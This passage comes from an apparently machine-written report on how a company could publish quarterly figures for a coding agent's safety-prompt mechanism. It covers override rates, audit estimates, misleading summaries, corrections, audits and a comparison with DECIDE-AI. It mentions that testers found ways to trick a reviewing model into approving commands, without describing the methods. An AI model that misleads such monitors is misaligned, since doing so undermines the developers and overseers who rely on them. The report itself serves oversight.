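| Exempt from checks | 1,850,000 | 92.5% of actions |
| **Trigger** | | |
| Prompts | 3,000 | 2.0% of checked actions, 0.15% of all actions |
| **Response** | | |
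| Approved (override) | 2,430 | 90% of 2,700 decisions |
| Refused (acceptance) | 270 | 10% of 2,700 decisions |
| Expired (action blocked) | 300 | 10% of 3,000 prompts |
| **Audit (weighted estimates)** | | |
| Warranted prompts | 295 | 9.8% of 3,000 prompts (8–12%) |
| Warranted prompts overridden | 49 | 18% of 265 decisions (8–33%) |
| Unwarranted prompts overridden | 2,381 | 98% of 2,435 decisions (97–99%) |
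| Dangerous checked actions without a prompt | 29 (1–164) | 0.02% of 147,000 |
| Sensitivity among checked actions | 295 of 324 | 91% (64% to over 99%, from the misses alone) |
| Dangerous checked actions that ran | 78 (36–224) | 24% of 324 |
| Dangerous exempt actions | Not measured | Not measured |
| **Changes in version** | | |
| Prompts under version 1, to mid-quarter | 1,900 | 2.4% of 80,000 checked actions |
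| Prompts under version 2, with a higher threshold | 1,100 | 1.6% of 70,000 checked actions |

The 78 dangerous actions that ran consist of 49 that developers approved and 29 that raised no prompt. This row is the most useful for a reader who wants to know how much protection the mechanism and the developers gave together, because it counts the failures of both. The rows above it count them separately.

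The version block shows that neither version had the overall trigger rate of 2.0%. To find out whether developers behaved differently after the change, the company would also have to split the responses and the audit by version, but the audit sample, with only six dangerous approvals, is too small to split. A company that plans to change a threshold should enlarge the audit sample that quarter, or make the change on the first day of a quarter.

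Parts of this layout already exist elsewhere. The version table in CHAI's *Responsible AI Checkpoint 1* (2025), a reporting checklist for AI in healthcare, has separate columns for the document version and the model version. Both are necessary because a company may correct its figures without changing the mechanism. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the template for online platforms' reports on content moderation, puts complaints and automated decisions on separate sheets and gives complaints that ended without a decision their own row, much like the expired prompts here. Platforms had to publish their first reports in this format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

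OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions would fill only some of the same blocks. Trębacz and colleagues give good figures for exposure and triggers and name the reviewing model. But they do not report what users decided in the three cases that reached them, and the audit block would be empty.

### Correct figures that mislead

The company could also take any of the following sentences from its data. The calculations are all correct.

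| Summary | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Developers approved 90% of flagged actions. | 2,430 ÷ 2,700 | About 98% of those approvals were right. |
| Developers' approvals were 98% correct. | 294 ÷ 300 | They approved 18% of the dangerous actions put to them. |
| The mechanism was 98% accurate. | 147,265 ÷ 150,000 | A mechanism that never triggered would score 99.8%. |
| The company blocked 570 flagged actions. | 270 + 300 | About 57% of them were harmless. |
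| Only 1 in 5,000 unflagged actions was dangerous. | 1 ÷ 5,000 | The sample covers only checked actions, and 78 dangerous ones ran. |
| 99.85% of actions raised no safety prompt. | 1,997,000 ÷ 2,000,000 | The mechanism never checked 92.5% of actions. |

A critic could quote the 90% as proof that the developers approve by reflex, and the company could quote the 98% as proof that they are careful.

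The third sentence is a risk wherever a form asks for "accuracy". The EU template has separate rows for each moderation system's accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity), and platforms must explain how they calculated them. This is much better than a single error rate, but the instructions ask for these figures "for automatically removed content", and nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone.

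Official announcements leave out denominators too. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) announced that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) adds that users contested 165 million, so platforms reversed about 30% of contested decisions. Neither figure shows how many uncontested decisions were wrong.

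### Severity, reviewer groups and small counts

It helps to break the audit down by severity, because a deleted temporary file and a leaked password should not count equally. For example, the judges could call an action serious if its damage cannot be undone.

| Severity | Dangerous approvals found | Correct refusals found | Estimated share overridden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 4 | 50 | 32 of 167 (19%) |
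| Serious | 2 | 30 | 16 of 97 (17%) |

Developers seem slightly more careful with serious dangers, but this comparison is fragile because it includes only two serious approvals. If the judges had graded one of them as minor, the shares would be 23% for minor dangers and 9% for serious ones. Judges could study serious dangers better by examining every approval that the classifier gave a very high danger score and sampling the rest more thinly. Each of the high-scoring approvals would then have a weight of 1.

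Comparisons between groups of reviewers need counts for the same reason. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, gives counts by level of experience for what clinicians did when an AI's recommendation differed from their first diagnosis. The last row for junior residents can be calculated from the totals.

| | Otology professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
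|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | 50 of 76 (66%) | 157 of 187 (84%) | 188 of 236 (80%) |
| Correct after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as the senior residents did, but this doesn't show that they knew better. When they rejected it, the two groups were right about equally often, and the gap between 42% and 47% could easily be chance. The junior residents were right noticeably less often when they rejected the advice. A table with only the acceptance rates would not have shown how often each group's rejections were right.

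Small counts also make figures jump from quarter to quarter. If the true number of misses at the invented company stayed the same, the judges would find about one per sample of 5,000 on average. By chance, they would find none in 37% of quarters and three or more in 8%. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% when they found none and 77% when they found three. As long as the mechanism stays the same, the company can combine the samples from four quarters and publish a yearly estimate beside the quarterly one.

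### Protecting people and withholding details from attackers

If a team has only one developer, a breakdown by team reveals how that person responds to prompts. The company can merge small teams or replace counts below a threshold, such as 10, with "fewer than 10". If only one count is hidden, readers may be able to work it out from the total. For example, if the table gives 270 refusals in total and the other teams' counts add up to 261, the hidden count is 9, so the company has to hide or merge another team's count too. It should also compare each new edition with the old ones, because a reader could subtract one edition's counts from another's.

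This rule should apply to counts about people, not to counts of dangers. The single miss in the audit is the smallest number in the table but one of the most important, and publishing it does not identify anyone.

The table can leave out the classifier's exact threshold, the full list of exempt commands and the text of any command the classifier missed, because attackers could use these details and readers don't need them to understand the table. Trębacz and colleagues disclosed that testers had found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands and that OpenAI was fixing them, but did not describe the methods. This is a reasonable compromise, though attackers can look for weaknesses themselves because Auto-review's code is public.

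Customers need to know the sensitivity for each type of attack to judge their own risk, but an attacker could use the same figures to pick the method that works best. The company could publish the overall figure at once and the breakdown after it has fixed the worst weakness. It could also use security as an excuse to hide a bad result, so an outside auditor should see everything, and the report should list what the company has withheld, why, and when it expects to publish it.

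### Correcting old figures

Suppose the company later discovers that a standing rule, not a person, approved 500 of the 2,430 actions. Those 500 never led to a prompt, so they belong in their own row. Suppose also that the rule made 60 of the 300 approvals in the audit sample, including one of the six dangerous ones. That leaves the judges with 5 dangerous cases among 240 approvals by people, and each of the 240 has a weight of 1,930 ÷ 240, or about 8.04.

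| | Edition 1 | Edition 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions approved by a person | 2,430 | 1,930 |
| Override rate | 90.0% of 2,700 | 87.7% of 2,200 |
| Warranted prompts | 9.8% of 3,000 | 11.4% of 2,500 |
| Warranted prompts overridden | 18% | 16% |

Correcting one logging error improved every main result. If the company made the correction only in the next quarter's report, readers would think the classifier and the developers had both got better. It should publish both the original and corrected columns, with the date of the correction and the reason for it, and keep the first edition available.

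Under EU rules, platforms may publish an updated report to correct errors or reflect a new method, but they must mark each version clearly with its number and date. They must keep every version public for at least five years. They must also describe any change that alters how they calculate their numbers or would have changed numbers already published.

### Letting outsiders check the figures

An outside auditor can repeat the arithmetic from the published table, but that will not reveal a faulty log or lenient judges. A proper audit starts from the raw records. The auditor confirms the number of actions, draws a new random sample, and has other judges assess it without seeing the first verdicts. The auditor draws the sample after the quarter has ended because a company that knew in advance which cases would be examined could treat them with special care.

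The auditor also needs to see what the developer saw. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and online platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs for an independent review.

Missing records can add more uncertainty to the override rate than sampling error does. Suppose the records for 15 of the 300 sampled approvals are missing, and the judges find that 6 of the other 285 were dangerous. Developers overrode 18% of warranted prompts, as before, if all 15 missing approvals were harmless, and 44% if all 15 were dangerous. The auditor should publish both figures, because a company might be more likely to lose the records of cases that went badly.

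### Comparison with DECIDE-AI

The closest existing standard for such a table is DECIDE-AI, a list of minimum items to report when clinicians first use an AI system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and present it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. The guideline is for single, small studies, so a quarterly report on a coding agent does not have to follow it, but several items deal with the same topics.

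| DECIDE-AI asks for | In the quarterly table | Missing from the quarterly table |
|---|---|---|
| How much people used the system, and whether they used it as intended | Actions, checks and prompts | Number of users, and use outside the intended purpose |
| Changes to the system during the study | Versions and trigger rates | Changes in outcomes after each one |
| Users' agreement with the system | Approvals and refusals | Reasons for overriding, and changes of mind |
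| Significant errors by the system, its equipment or its users | Unwarranted prompts, misses and dangerous approvals | Causes, consequences and whether anyone can correct them |
| Who the users were and how they learned | Nothing | Experience, training and learning curves |

The last column shows what the company should add in notes below the table. Developers' reasons for overriding would be especially useful, because frequent complaints about the same rule would help explain why 90% of the prompts were unwarranted.

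A study could satisfy DECIDE-AI's item on agreement by reporting that clinicians followed 80% of recommendations, without anyone judging whether they were right to follow them. The item on errors covers some of this, since it includes users' errors and their rate. But it is limited to significant errors and does not require a random sample of the cases in which nobody noticed one. The audit block is therefore an important addition to DECIDE-AI's items.

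The table also needs a definition of "agreement". *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI advice to teams of cancer specialists, recommends that researchers report how often the AI disagrees with the team's first decision and how often the team then adopts the AI's advice. Only one study in the review had measured the second rate. In that study, the AI disagreed in about 30% of cases and the team changed its decision in about half of those, or 15% of all cases. This approach suits drug alerts, because the doctor's original order is already on record, but not permission prompts, because the developer usually has no recorded opinion before the prompt appears.

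Even these two rates can miss harmful changes. In the ear study, clinicians changed 46 diagnoses from right to wrong after seeing the AI's recommendation. In 33 of those cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so a table that covered only disagreements would have left them out.

Studies often omit the items that matter most here. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of those specific to AI. None reported how much people had used the system or listed its errors. The comparison is a little harsh, because about half of the studies predate the guideline and some may have tested only the AI's diagnoses, with no clinician acting on them. But *Reporting Gaps and Challenges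 in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found similar gaps when it applied a different checklist to medical trials. Only 33.8% of reports fully described how people and the AI interacted, and 36.5% fully reported an analysis of errors.

Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline does not prove that a study was well designed. They also let researchers satisfy an item by stating that they did not measure something and explaining why. The invented company could do the same for its exempt actions, explaining in a note why nobody has judged a sample of them and when someone will.
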